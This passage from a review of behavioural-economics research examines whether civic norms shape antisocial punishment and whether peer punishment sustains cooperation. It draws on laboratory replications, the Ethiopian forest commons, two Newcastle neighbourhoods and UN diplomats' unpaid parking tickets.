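The first claim may depend on how antisocial punishment is defined. Fu and Putterman, in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?* (2018), re-sorted the sixteen-city data using the other definition, which counts punishment as perverse if the target gave at least the group average. The ranking of cities barely changed. Cities' shares of antisocial and perverse punishment had a correlation of 0.93, and contributions were lower where either share was higher.

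The choice of definition matters more for what below-average contributors do after being punished by someone who gave no more than they did. Such punishment is antisocial but not perverse. In the eight cities with the least antisocial punishment, each point of it preceded a rise of about 0.9 tokens in the target's next contribution, as much as a point from a more generous member did. In the other eight, the rise was 0.2 tokens after a point from someone who gave no more than the target and 0.4 after a point from someone who gave more. So some of the punishment that the sixteen-city researchers counted as antisocial probably did some good. Across all the cities, contributions fell only when the target had given at least the average and the punisher had given no more than the target. The fall was about 0.4 tokens per point.

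Some of these changes would have happened without punishment, because people drift towards what the rest of their group gives. When Fu and Putterman allowed for people's positions in the group, the harm from perverse punishment shrank to about 0.2 tokens a point in the eight more antisocial cities and was no longer statistically significant in the others. With the same adjustment, each point against a below-average contributor was associated with a rise of 0.9 tokens in the less antisocial cities and 0.3 in the more antisocial ones. Punishing the wrong people therefore can't be the whole explanation, since punishing low contributors also achieved less in the more antisocial cities.

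They also checked whether people in some cities had more chances to punish antisocially, and to some extent this was true. Cases in which a member could punish a below-average contributor without having given more themselves made up 11.8 percent of all opportunities in the more antisocial cities, against 5.8 percent in the others. But people in the more antisocial cities also used a larger share of those chances, 28.5 percent against 16.5 percent, so a difference in inclination remains.

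Andrews used the same data to test whether people who gave more were punished less. They were in fourteen of the sixteen cities, while Riyadh and Muscat showed no significant relationship. Larger contributions did not bring more punishment in any city. Even people who gave little usually punished non-contributors more often and more heavily than people who gave everything.

This is compatible with the original finding, because the most generous members can be punished least even in a city with a great deal of antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment depends on how much the target gave relative to the punisher, while Andrews looked at the absolute number of tokens the target gave. Suppose a member who gave 4 tokens assigns two punishment points to someone who gave 6 and one to someone who gave 18. All three points are antisocial, since both targets gave more than the punisher, but the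 person who gave 18 received less punishment than the person who gave 6.

The size of that advantage also matters to someone deciding how much to give. Andrews found that each extra token contributed generally reduced punishment by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens. The analysis appears to treat each pair of punisher and target separately, so an extra token would reduce the total punishment from the other three members by 0.15 to 0.30 tokens. Contributing it leaves the giver better off only if that reduction exceeds 0.2 tokens. On these figures, people would have a selfish reason to contribute in only some cities, even though nearly everyone punishes low contributors more than high contributors.

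A milder form of the first claim still holds. Norms may affect how strongly people favour contributors when they punish, but even where norms are weak, generosity is not what people punish most. Neither reanalysis compared its own measure with civic norms or the rule of law, so the evidence for a link to norms still comes from the original regressions.

### New players in some of the same places

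Gächter also co-authored the study whose result is hardest to reconcile with the sixteen-city finding. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, analysed the choices of 360 students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. They recruited the British students in Nottingham and the Turkish ones in Istanbul, two of the original cities.

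The students first played one round without punishment. Each chose a contribution, filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens, and guessed what the others would actually give. The table entry for that guess predicts the person's contribution, which lets the researchers separate willingness to cooperate from expectations about others. The students then played one round with punishment, in which each punishment point cost the punisher one token and took two from the person punished. Because there was only one such round, nobody could take revenge for earlier punishment or punish in the hope of better behaviour later.

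| Country | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Expected from others without punishment | Expected from others with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.10 | 8.06 | 8.88 | 8.89 |
| Britain | 7.88 | 10.39 | 8.72 | 10.08 |
| Morocco | 4.63 | 5.36 | 6.22 | 6.95 |
| Turkey | 5.65 | 5.47 | 8.38 | 8.22 |

The team expected more antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey. Instead, it was close to zero there and slightly higher in the United States and Britain, while people punished free riders about equally in both pairs of countries. Conditional cooperators were the largest group in all four countries. Taken at face value, these results contradict the first claim, since students from very different societies chose much the same targets.

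The result counts less against the claim if the claim is only about civic norms. Turkey has the strongest civic norms in the meta-analysis, so that claim would predict no antisocial punishment in Istanbul, and the high level in the original experiment was the exception. The result is harder to reconcile with an explanation based on the rule of law, which is weaker in Turkey and Morocco than in the other two countries. It also makes revenge a more likely motive, because the Istanbul students in the original experiment had ten rounds in which to retaliate. However, the new game also had a weaker penalty per point and a lower limit on punishment, among other differences, so it cannot isolate the effect of repetition.

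Weber and colleagues' simulation seems to only partly support their conclusion that differences in cooperation come mostly from beliefs about others. Without punishment, beliefs account for 37 percent of the gap between the two pairs of countries and cooperative attitudes for 14 percent, which leaves about half unexplained. With punishment, the figures are 38 and 5 percent. The table also shows that beliefs explain Morocco better than Turkey, where students expected nearly as much from others as Americans did but gave less.

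Contributions rose significantly with punishment only in the United States and Britain, but this is only weak support for the second claim. The American gain was 0.96 tokens and the Moroccan gain 0.73, a difference of about a quarter of a token. Britain and Turkey differ more clearly, but Turkey's norms are strong, so that contrast cannot support a claim about civic norms. Expectations may be a better explanation. American and British students expected more punishment for giving too little than Moroccan and Turkish students did, and the Moroccans expected the least. The Americans and British also overestimated how much others would punish, so some of their extra cooperation may have depended on that mistake.

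Antisocial punishment does not always disappear when a game lasts a single round. In earlier one-shot games, Gächter and Herrmann found it in Russia but found almost none in Switzerland. Revenge for an earlier round cannot explain the Russian result, although some low contributors may have pre-emptively punished people they expected to punish them. The first claim holds here, at least as a difference between two countries with different norms. The second also holds, since the gain was larger in Switzerland. The near-zero gains in Russia are consistent with the third claim but do not prove it.

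*Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* (Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani, 2016) compared India with the United States using a quite different game, with 2,400 people recruited online and paired up. One player could take 20 cents from the other, who could then pay 10 cents to destroy 30 cents of the first player's money. Starting amounts varied, so only some thefts left the victim poorer than the thief. The game involved no contributions, so antisocial punishment meant paying to destroy the money of a partner who had taken nothing.

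Among victims who were still at least as well off as the thief, 11 percent of Americans and 19 percent of Indians punished. When the theft left the victim behind, 27 percent of Americans and 50 percent of Indians did. Americans rarely punished partners who had not stolen, but Indians punished them about as often as they punished thieves who had not ended up ahead of them. The same pattern appeared when the researchers reanalysed an earlier study, in which 16 percent of Indian and 3 percent of American players punished antisocially. The game had one round and only one player could punish, so retaliation was impossible. Bone and colleagues suggest that some people punish to gain status over a partner, which would explain why Indian players reacted strongly to falling behind but little to theft itself.

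They scored India at 6.84 on civic norms and the United States at 8.73. India's score is lower than that of any country in the sixteen-city experiment, so the result extends the link between weak norms and antisocial punishment slightly beyond the original range. That favours the first claim, though with only two countries, almost any national difference could be responsible. Indian players also punished more in every situation, and people who do paid tasks online may be unrepresentative in different ways in each country. The game does not test the other two claims, because it involved no cooperation for punishment to raise.

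### Changing the group instead of the country

Although experimenters can't assign people to a country, they can vary how cooperative people's partners are. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports two experiments that did this, with 544 and 495 participants. Each person played 25 scored rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player always does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The partner changed every round and was in fact a computer program. It cooperated 60 percent of the time for some participants and 40 percent for others, and the researchers told participants in advance which behaviour would be more common.

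When cooperation was common, cooperators were more likely to punish defectors. This fits the first claim, because changing what was normal changed how people punished. But defectors were also more likely to punish cooperators, the reverse of the pattern across cities. The researchers suggest that defecting is more embarrassing when most people cooperate, and that some defectors respond by punishing the partner who made them look bad. Both effects were small, and in both conditions people were far more likely to punish defectors than cooperators.

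The increase may also have occurred because people who still defect among mostly cooperative partners are an unusually hostile group. Only people who defect can punish antisocially by this definition, and in the first experiment participants defected in about 30 percent of rounds when cooperation was common and 44 percent when it was not. Overall, the first claim holds only in part. Testing the other two would require comparing games with and without punishment, which the researchers did not do.

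A second experiment made that comparison while varying who was in the group. Molenmaker, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation*, randomly assigned 144 students at Leiden University to groups of four. Uniform groups had only psychology students or only pedagogy students. Divided groups had two of each, and everyone could see who studied what. The groups played 20 rounds with punishment and 20 without, in varying order. In each round, members contributed either all their money or none of it.

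Without punishment, uniform and divided groups cooperated about equally, contributing 63.5 and 62.7 percent of the possible amount. With punishment, contributions rose by 16.6 percentage points to 80.1 percent in uniform groups, but by only 4.5 points to 67.2 percent in divided groups, although members of both received about the same amount of punishment.

The difference was in whom people punished. Members of divided groups punished someone from the other course in 20.2 percent of cases and someone from their own in 17.7 percent, whether or not the target had contributed. This 2.5-point bias seems too small to eliminate three-quarters of the gain. Probably more important, members of divided groups distinguished less sharply between contributors and free riders, so contributing did less to protect anyone from punishment. Open feuding between the two courses is an unlikely explanation, because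 people could not see who had punished them.

In a follow-up experiment, Molenmaker and colleagues asked students to punish members of groups they did not belong to. When a group mixed students from two courses, the participants again punished people from the other course more often than people from their own (40.5 against 36.7 percent). When each course had its own group, the rates were almost identical (39.5 and 39.3 percent). If the participants had simply disliked the other course, they would have punished its students more often in both settings. The researchers conclude that people used punishment to mark the boundary between "us" and "them".

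These students lived under the same laws and were randomly assigned to each kind of group, so differences in national norms cannot explain the result. The result supports a broader version of the second claim, that the gain from punishment depends on the social setting. Random assignment makes the cause clear, though there were only 18 groups of each kind. On the first claim, the result shows that people's aim can change while their civic norms stay the same. It does not test the third claim, because no group lacked norms. It also fits the suggestion that students in some of the sixteen cities saw the strangers in their group as outsiders. If so, national scores for norms and trust may predict the effect of punishment partly because they reflect how readily people treat strangers as members of their own group.

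## Field evidence from forests, neighbourhoods and diplomatic parking

Students in laboratory experiments play for small sums with strangers they don't have to meet again, whereas people who share a forest or a street know one another and have to live with the results of what they do. Field researchers have much less control than experimenters, but they can see what happens when punishment is part of ordinary life, including who punishes.

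### Forest user groups in Ethiopia

In the Bale Mountains of Ethiopia, livestock were eating so many young trees that the forest could not renew itself, and about 3 percent of it was disappearing each year. In 2000, the Oromia state government and the German development agency GIZ divided one forest into blocks and gave each of 56 existing Arsi Oromo groups the right to manage one. A member who grazes cattle there gets the whole benefit, while the group shares the damage. Groups with fewer young trees pay a higher rent collectively, so members have to deal with free riders themselves.

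The outcome measure is the number of young trees per hectare. In 2005 it ranged from 13 to over 165 across groups and averaged about 67.

*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld 2010) compared 49 of the groups. To identify conditional cooperators, the researchers had members play an anonymous game once and state how much they would give for every amount the other player might give. They measured enforcement with a survey about the time members spent patrolling the forest. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and patrols were a key way these members enforced cooperation. People patrolled even though they could have left the work to others (the second-order free-rider problem).

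Rustagi later concluded that such studies may overstate the role of conditional cooperation because they left out the groups' written rules. In 46 percent of groups, members had agreed to ban grazing for two to five months a year. *The Interdependence of Rules and Civic Values in Commons Management* and a later version of the same work, *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital in Commons Management*, use an equation of the same form as the interaction equation given earlier, with the length of the ban as P and the strength of conditional cooperation as N. In the later version, an increase of one standard deviation in the interaction term was associated with 24 more young trees per hectare. Conditional cooperation alone made no clear difference. Rules alone mostly had a negative coefficient, which was sometimes statistically significant.

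Rustagi's study is the best field evidence for the third claim, that punishment brings no gain without prior norms. Unlike surveys of civic attitudes, its measure of conditional cooperation has a natural zero, where a player's contribution was unrelated to the other player's. At that score, longer grazing bans were not associated with more young trees, and may have been associated with fewer. Rustagi suggests that unenforced rules may frustrate people, or that free riders may punish those who try to enforce them. But the estimate comes from about fifty groups, and a ban on grazing is not quite the same as a power to punish.

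The rules were not randomly assigned, so groups with both rules and conditional cooperators may have had other advantages. Rustagi's most convincing check relies on the fact that cattle eat young broadleaf trees but avoid conifers. If these groups had better soil or more rain, both kinds of tree should have benefited. The interaction between rules and conditional cooperators predicted more young broadleaf trees, especially *Hagenia abyssinica*, which cattle find very palatable, but had almost no effect on young conifers. Comparisons between neighbouring groups gave similar results.

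Conditional cooperators in groups with grazing rules also spent twice as much time monitoring the forest as those in groups without such rules, and were almost certain that their group would punish free riders. A written rule probably helps by settling what counts as an offence, which reduces disagreement about whom to punish.

Much also depends on who holds the power to punish. In an experiment reported in *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups*, Kosfeld and Rustagi (2015) let real leaders of the forest groups punish members as a third party. The leaders faced the same situation but used this power very differently. Groups had relatively healthy forests when their leaders' punishments emphasised equality and efficiency, and relatively poor ones when their leaders were antisocial and punished indiscriminately.

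The pattern resembles the sixteen-city result, but differences between national cultures cannot explain it, since all these leaders lived in one part of one country and worked under the same programme. It supports the first claim only loosely, because the leaders' choices in the game show how they punish, not which norms they hold. The direction of cause is also uncertain, as punishing everyone alike may ruin a forest, but leaders might also come to punish this way after years of trying to protect a failing one.

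### Two neighbourhoods in Newcastle

Schroeder, Pepper and Nettle (2014), in *Local norms of cheating and the cultural evolution of crime and punishment*, studied two neighbourhoods in Newcastle upon Tyne, England, that are similar in size, layout and ethnic composition. Neighbourhood A is fairly affluent and has little crime. Neighbourhood B lost its main employers when mining and shipbuilding collapsed, and has a lot of crime and antisocial behaviour.

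The researchers delivered questionnaires and a game by hand to households from the electoral roll, and 260 people took part. In the game, three residents of the same neighbourhood each started with £10. Player 1 could take any whole number of pounds from Player 2. Player 3 decided, for each possible theft, whether to pay £2 to make Player 1 lose £6. Because the fine did not grow with the theft, even certain punishment could not deter a purely selfish person from the largest thefts. Someone who expected a fine would lose £1 by taking £5 but gain £4 by taking all £10.

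| Median answer | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in neighbours (10 = most) | 8 | 5 |
| Own acceptance of cheating (1 = never OK) | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Cheating expected of neighbours (10 = everyone would) | 3.00 | 5.50 |
| Difference £2 makes to weekly budget (10 = largest) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Thefts punished, out of ten | 6 | 3 |

Residents of Neighbourhood B stole more and punished theft less than residents of Neighbourhood A, but they condemned cheating almost as strongly. The questions about cheating covered the same three kinds as the index of civic norms in the sixteen-city experiment. Converted to that index, the medians are about 9.7 for Neighbourhood A and 9.5 for Neighbourhood B, close to the strongest national norms in the experiment. National averages and medians from two neighbourhoods are not strictly comparable, but the index would clearly have shown almost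 none of the difference between these two places.

They differed in what people thought their neighbours did. Residents who believed that cheating was common stole more and were less likely to expect a third party to punish theft. The questionnaire asked about cheating at public expense, while the game involved stealing from one person, but signs that others break one norm can lead people to break a different one. In earlier field experiments cited by Schroeder and colleagues, graffiti and litter each led more people to steal an envelope containing money.

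The first claim therefore needs to distinguish what people condemn from what they expect of others. Condemnation alone cannot explain why Neighbourhood B punished less. Trust explains some of the difference, and so does money. £2 mattered more to people there, so some of what looks like a weaker norm may be poverty. Among people to whom £2 meant little, those who trusted their neighbours punished more. Once the researchers allowed for trust, the value of £2 and the interaction between them, neighbourhood no longer reliably predicted punishment.

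A second study tested one of these links experimentally. Residents of Neighbourhood B who learned that cheating was uncommon in their area became more likely to expect third-party punishment. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that beliefs and behaviour can reinforce each other, because people who see cheating expect less punishment and so cheat more, which others then see. If so, two communities with the same values could end up with very different levels of crime after an economic shock. Because every player in the game faced possible punishment, the study did not test whether punishment reduces theft, and it provides no evidence on the second and third claims.

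### UN diplomats in New York

In Ethiopia and Newcastle, the people who could punish came from the same community as those they punished, but in New York City they did not. Until late 2002, officers there could ticket United Nations diplomats' cars, but diplomatic immunity meant that nothing happened if the diplomats didn't pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million.

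Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used these tickets to see how officials from 149 countries behave when only their own norms restrain them. They measured norms at home with a corruption index based mostly on surveys of country experts and investors. The index has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and higher scores mean more corruption.

Diplomats from more corrupt countries left more parking tickets unpaid. After adjusting for the size of the mission, a drop in corruption score from Nigeria's 1.01 to Norway's −2.35 was associated with about 80 percent fewer unpaid tickets. The relationship held after controlling for national income, official salaries and the number of cars per mission. It also held for tickets issued at night and well away from the UN, where parking had little to do with work, and for tickets issued to cars blocking fire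 hydrants.

The corruption index is a rough guide to any one country. Its simple correlation with unpaid tickets per diplomat was only 0.18. Kuwait had the most unpaid tickets per diplomat despite a better than average corruption score. Greece, which had some of the weakest civic norms in the sixteen-city experiment, had almost none. Turkey and Oman had none, but only because their diplomats paid the many fines they received.

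In October 2002, the US State Department allowed New York City to take the official plates from any diplomatic vehicle with three or more unpaid tickets. The city immediately took plates from vehicles from 30 countries as a warning to others. The table shows unpaid tickets per diplomat per year for some missions.

| Country | Corruption index | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
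| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 0.50 | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Benin | 0.76 | 50.4 | 6.50 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Comoros | 0.80 | 10.1 | 5.23 |
| Russia | 0.69 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The average mission went from about 196 unpaid tickets a year to fewer than 4, a fall of 98 percent. Part of that fall followed the attack on the World Trade Center in September 2001, but Fisman and Miguel found a much sharper drop when enforcement began. When they also counted paid tickets, their estimate still implied a fall of about 94 percent a year, so diplomats seem to have stopped most of their illegal parking rather than just started paying for it.

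Unpaid tickets fell about as steeply for corrupt countries as for others. The coefficient on the interaction between corruption and enforcement was −0.01, with a standard error of 0.28, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible. Individual missions varied more. Unpaid tickets fell by 87 percent for Benin and by about half for the Comoros, though the Comoros had only three diplomats.

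These results count against the second claim if it is meant to cover punishment by an outside authority. Enforcement reduced unpaid tickets by about the same percentage whatever the norms in the diplomats' home countries, which corresponds to a β₃ of about zero. The absolute reduction was usually largest where norms were weak, because diplomats from countries like Norway had no tickets to begin with, and that would make β₃ negative. The results count even more strongly against the third claim, because Egyptian diplomats, with an unpaid ticket each every two or three days, showed little sign of following a norm of legal parking, yet a credible penalty changed their behaviour almost at once.

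### Deterrence and what the city supplied

The diplomats may have complied without coming to believe that they should. The speed of the change suggests deterrence, since values rarely shift within weeks. Unpaid tickets fell sharply, but diplomats from more corrupt countries still had more of them, which also suggests deterrence. If the penalty had given everyone the same new norm, the relative difference between countries should have shrunk.

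Diplomats' behaviour under immunity also suggests that norms weaken when nobody enforces them. The longer diplomats stayed in New York, the more tickets they left unpaid, and the increase was especially large among those from countries with little corruption. They may have lost some respect for the rule or needed time to discover that they could ignore it. The best test of whether enforcement creates norms would be to restore immunity and see whether people who had grown used to parking legally continued to do so, but the city has had no reason to try this.

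New York also provided much of what a group of peers would have to set up for itself to punish its members. Published rules defined the offence, and paid officers looked for violations, so diplomats did not have to punish each other. The city recorded each ticket against a number plate. Diplomats who lost their plates had no obvious way to take revenge on the officer responsible. Above all, officers mostly ticketed cars that had broken the rules. If they had ticketed legally parked cars just as often, parking legally would not have lowered a diplomat's risk of a ticket.

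Norms still mattered, but they were the enforcers' norms. Diplomats from countries with weak norms responded to an authority staffed by people from elsewhere. A government that wanted the same result at home would usually have to recruit officers from the population whose behaviour it wanted to change, and some of them might resemble the antisocial leaders in Ethiopia. The parking case refutes the third claim for outside enforcement but not for peer punishment.

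### How often people punish at their own cost

*Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), by the philosopher Francesco Guala, raised a more basic objection to applying laboratory results to daily life. Guala accepted that participants in experiments will pay to punish free riders, but argued that this doesn't explain how people cooperate outside the laboratory. He found no evidence that small egalitarian societies rely on costly punishment by individuals. Communities that solve cooperation problems usually have institutions that coordinate punishment and reduce the burden on those who punish. If Guala is right, the peer punishment game measures a real inclination to punish but is a poor model of how groups enforce their rules.

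Gächter replied that punishment should be rare wherever it works, because the threat is enough. The Zurich experiment gives this some support because contributions jumped before anyone had used the power to punish. But a community where everyone fears punishment can look much like one where nobody would punish, so the absence of punishment is weak evidence for either side.

Anthropologists who have counted actual cases disagree about how much third parties do. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield, Ringen and colleagues, 2023) describes two such studies. In 333 customary court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, third parties often played important roles, mainly to restore relationships. An analysis of 444 transgressions among the Mentawai of Indonesia found no evidence that third parties punished offenders, though they often mediated. Victims or other aggrieved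 people were more likely to demand the penalty.

Garfield, Ringen and their co-authors coded ethnographic documents on 131 mostly non-industrial societies. Punishment that damages a person's reputation was more common in egalitarian societies and in those that did not store food, while material penalties were more common in societies that stored food. The first result fits Guala's view, because gossip and ridicule usually require little sacrifice from the punisher. The study covered adultery, rape, cowardice in war and violations of religious or food norms, and of these only cowardice in war closely resembles free riding on a shared effort.

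*Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, a newer study by Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, estimates that third-party punishment was present in 94 percent of 60 largely non-industrial societies, against 67 percent for retaliation by victims. A type of punishment counted as present only if it appeared in at least two passages, each confirmed by two coders. The estimate does not contradict Guala, who never denied that communities punish people in the broad sense the study uses. It defines punishment as any action that leaves an offender worse off, however much or little the punisher loses, and it includes punishment by institutions. Ethnographers may also write more about public trials than private quarrels, which would make retaliation look rarer than it was.

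The forest patrols in Ethiopia are better evidence against Guala, because members give up hours of their time to patrol. But conditional cooperators patrolled twice as much in groups with written grazing rules, the kind of institution that Guala thought made enforcement work.

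## Experiments in which sanctions build cooperation

In most of the laboratory experiments so far, researchers decided who could punish, and participants could not leave their groups. Outside the laboratory, people can often change employers, clubs or towns. If they avoided groups where others might punish them, peer punishment could not support much cooperation, however well it worked on people who could not leave. The best evidence for the creator reading comes from an experiment that let people move between groups.

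### A choice between two groups

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published this experiment in 2006, and *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes it in detail. The 84 participants played 30 rounds in populations of twelve. At the start of each round, everyone chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, then played the public goods game with whoever had made the same choice. The endowment of 20 tokens, the group's return on contributions and the price of punishment were the same as in the sixteen-city experiment. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on punishing or rewarding each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token. A player earned 40 tokens if nobody contributed and 52 if everybody contributed everything and nobody punished. After each round, everyone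 saw what people in both groups had given and earned.

In the first round, only 37 percent of participants chose the sanctioning group. Its members gave 12.7 tokens on average, compared with 7.3 in the other group. Eleven of the 84 participants gave at least 15 tokens and punished low contributors. Their efforts were expensive, and the sanctioning group earned 38.1 tokens per person, compared with 44.4 in the other group. People who gave 5 tokens or less earned 49.7 tokens in the group without sanctions and 30.2 in the group with them.

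At that point free riding outside the sanctioning group was the most profitable choice, and more people chose it in the second round. But free riders depend on others' contributions, so their earnings soon fell. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free riders outside it. By the tenth round, members of the sanctioning group were contributing 90 percent of their endowment. By the last round, 93 percent of participants had joined that group, and contributions in the other group had collapsed.

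Most people changed how much they gave as soon as they switched groups. Of those who joined the sanctioning group, 80 percent raised their contribution, and 27 percent went from giving nothing in one round to giving everything in the next. Of those who left it, 71 percent gave less, and 17 percent went from giving everything to giving nothing. Evidently people gave where it paid to give or where they expected others to give, and had not become more generous in general.

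Newcomers also took up punishing, which is harder to explain because they could have left it to others. Yet 63 percent of participants punished immediately whenever they joined. Gürerk attributes this to conformity, the tendency to do what others in a group do even when something else pays better. Punishing also cost less as free riders disappeared. Towards the end, high contributors who punished earned under 2 percent less than those who did not.

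Newcomers may punish out of conformity, but someone who has just started giving 20 tokens also has a new grievance against anyone who gives 5. Punishment spread more slowly among newcomers in *Voting with Feet* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2009), a later version of the experiment without rewards. There, 66 percent of newcomers did not punish in the round they arrived. Earnings rose from 40.1 to 49.1 tokens for newcomers who gave a lot but did not punish, and fell from 40.4 to 35.4 for those who gave a lot and punished. Still, of the 92 participants who ever faced a lower contributor in the punishing group, 82 percent punished one at least once.

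The later version also shows that the original result did not depend on rewards. In its last round, 88 of 96 participants were in the punishing group, and 87 of them gave all 20 tokens. When Gürerk tested a group that could only reward, cooperation started fairly high and then declined.

### How much choosing matters

People who choose a group with punishment may differ from those who avoid it. To measure how much this mattered, Gürerk and colleagues ran the game again with new participants who could not choose their group. They moved each participant between the two groups exactly as someone in the original game had moved, so the groups changed size in the same way without attracting particular kinds of people.

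| | Chose their group | Assigned to a group |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution with punishment, all rounds | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Contribution without punishment, all rounds | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| First-round contribution with punishment | 13.2 | 8.7 |
| Lower contributors punished, first five rounds | 81% | 44% |

Even when the researchers assigned people to groups, contributions were about 7 tokens higher with punishment than without it. Letting people choose their group added nearly 8 more. Average contributions also varied much less across the punishing groups when people chose, with a standard deviation of less than 1 token, compared with about 6 when they were assigned. Slow growth in group size does not explain the success, because groups that kept the same six members throughout did about as well as the assigned groups that grew.

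This result partly supports both readings. Letting people choose their group brought together a minority who were already willing to contribute and to punish, and punishment let them impose their standard on others, as the amplifier reading would predict. But most people who ended up cooperating had started outside the punishing group, where average contributions were low. A standard model of fairness preferences, which the researchers adapted to their game, implies that three purely selfish members would rule out stable cooperation in a punishing group of any size. Yet punishing groups of eleven or twelve reached almost full cooperation. So punishment spread cooperation from a willing minority to nearly everyone.

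### Seven European laboratories

Eighty-four people in seven populations is a small sample for such a striking result. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the original version, including the rewards, with 1,008 people in seven countries in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*. They decided in advance to count a laboratory's result as a successful replication only if it met three conditions in the last round. First, at least 75 percent of participants had to choose the sanctioning group, with a majority doing so in significantly more than half of the populations. Second, contributions had to be significantly higher in the sanctioning group than in the other group. Third, earnings had to be significantly higher as well.

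| Laboratory | Chose sanctions, round 1 | Chose sanctions, round 30 | Final contribution with sanctions | Final earnings with sanctions | Final earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
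| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

Five laboratories met all three conditions. Warsaw did not meet the earnings condition, and Oxford met neither that condition nor the one on the share of people who joined, though the averages in both still favoured the sanctioning group. More than half of the participants in every laboratory chose sanctions from the start, so the initial reluctance to join did not replicate. The sanctioning group earned less in the first round in every laboratory, which did replicate the early losses.

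Earnings in Warsaw and Oxford seem to have fallen short because people there were still punishing in the last round. Without that punishment, and with the same contributions, members of the sanctioning group would have earned about 5 tokens more in Warsaw and 6 more in Oxford. In the other five laboratories, last-round punishment reduced earnings by between 0.7 and 1.9 tokens. National norms are unlikely to explain Oxford's result, because punishment raised contributions by 8 tokens in Nottingham, which is in the same country.

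Doing better than a group without sanctions is a fairly weak test of a punishment system. In an experiment by Fehr and Williams, participants could also move to a group that first agreed on a norm and then punished, or to one that elected a judge to do the punishing. They preferred both to ordinary peer punishment. The more prosocial participants joined these groups first and quickly established a norm of high contributions.

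### Early costs and late gains

The migration experiments lasted 30 rounds, three times as long as the punishment part of the sixteen-city experiment. Length matters because people pay for punishment early and benefit later. Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested this directly in a 2008 experiment, which Yong (2008) describes in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*. In it, 207 people played in fixed groups of three for 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment. Each token contributed paid 0.5 tokens to every group member.

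Over 10 rounds, punishment raised contributions by 3.6 tokens but lowered earnings by 4.7 tokens a round. Over 50 rounds, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3. In this game, an extra token of average contribution adds half a token to average earnings. Higher contributions should therefore have added 1.8 tokens to earnings in the 10-round groups, so punishment must have cost about 6.5 tokens per person per round. The same calculation gives a cost of roughly 2 tokens in the 50-round groups.

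Even in the first ten rounds, people who knew they would play 50 gave more and punished less than people who knew they would play only ten. Gächter's explanation, quoted in Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, is again that the threat of punishment is usually enough. In the fiftieth round, with no future cooperation left to protect, average earnings dropped sharply.

This result casts some doubt on the failures in the sixteen-city experiment, where the outcomes might have been different after 50 rounds. But costs fall only if punishment leads to cooperation instead of more punishment. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that the long experiment restricted the punishment strategies people could use. If people can carry feuds from one round to the next, extra rounds might only add to the losses.

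### Passing a punishing habit to new members

Cooperation in these experiments spread among people who played together throughout. A norm in a real community also has to survive as members leave and others replace them. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, studied this with chains of student groups at the University of California, Davis. Each group of ten played ten rounds and counted as one generation. In one experiment, each generation left written advice for the next, and in the other, some members came back to play with newcomers.

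Players could contribute up to 50 cents a round, which the researchers doubled and shared equally. Anyone could punish by setting a minimum contribution, and anyone who gave less paid a fine of 10 cents per punisher. If nine people gave 50 cents and one gave nothing, the free rider netted 90 cents and the others 40 cents each. Four punishers would reduce the free rider's 90 cents to 50, which is what each player would have netted if all ten had given 50 cents. Deterrence therefore required at least four people to punish at the same time.

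Whether groups developed a habit of punishing depended on what it cost. When punishing was free, about eight people in ten did it. When it cost 2 or 5 cents, it remained uncommon or faded away. At 1 cent, punishing first fell to a low level in all four chains, then rose over several generations until four or five people were doing it. The initial fall occurred even in a chain that started with strong advice to punish. Baum and Richerson suggest that groups may have had to see free riding go unpunished before they recognised the need for enforcement. In the experiment with returning members, one veteran who called for punishment made no difference to newcomers, but two raised the share who punished from 14 to 38 percent.

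A norm of enforcement developed in this experiment, which only partly supports the view that punishment creates cooperation. The first generations with no experienced members already gave about 45 of their 50 cents, so there was little room for cooperation to grow. The rules also made the norm safer than it would be in most peer punishment games, because nobody who gave the full 50 cents could be fined. Baum and Richerson doubt that the result would hold in less cooperative cultures, where a taste for antisocial punishment might slow the process.

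### Behaviour after the incentives are gone

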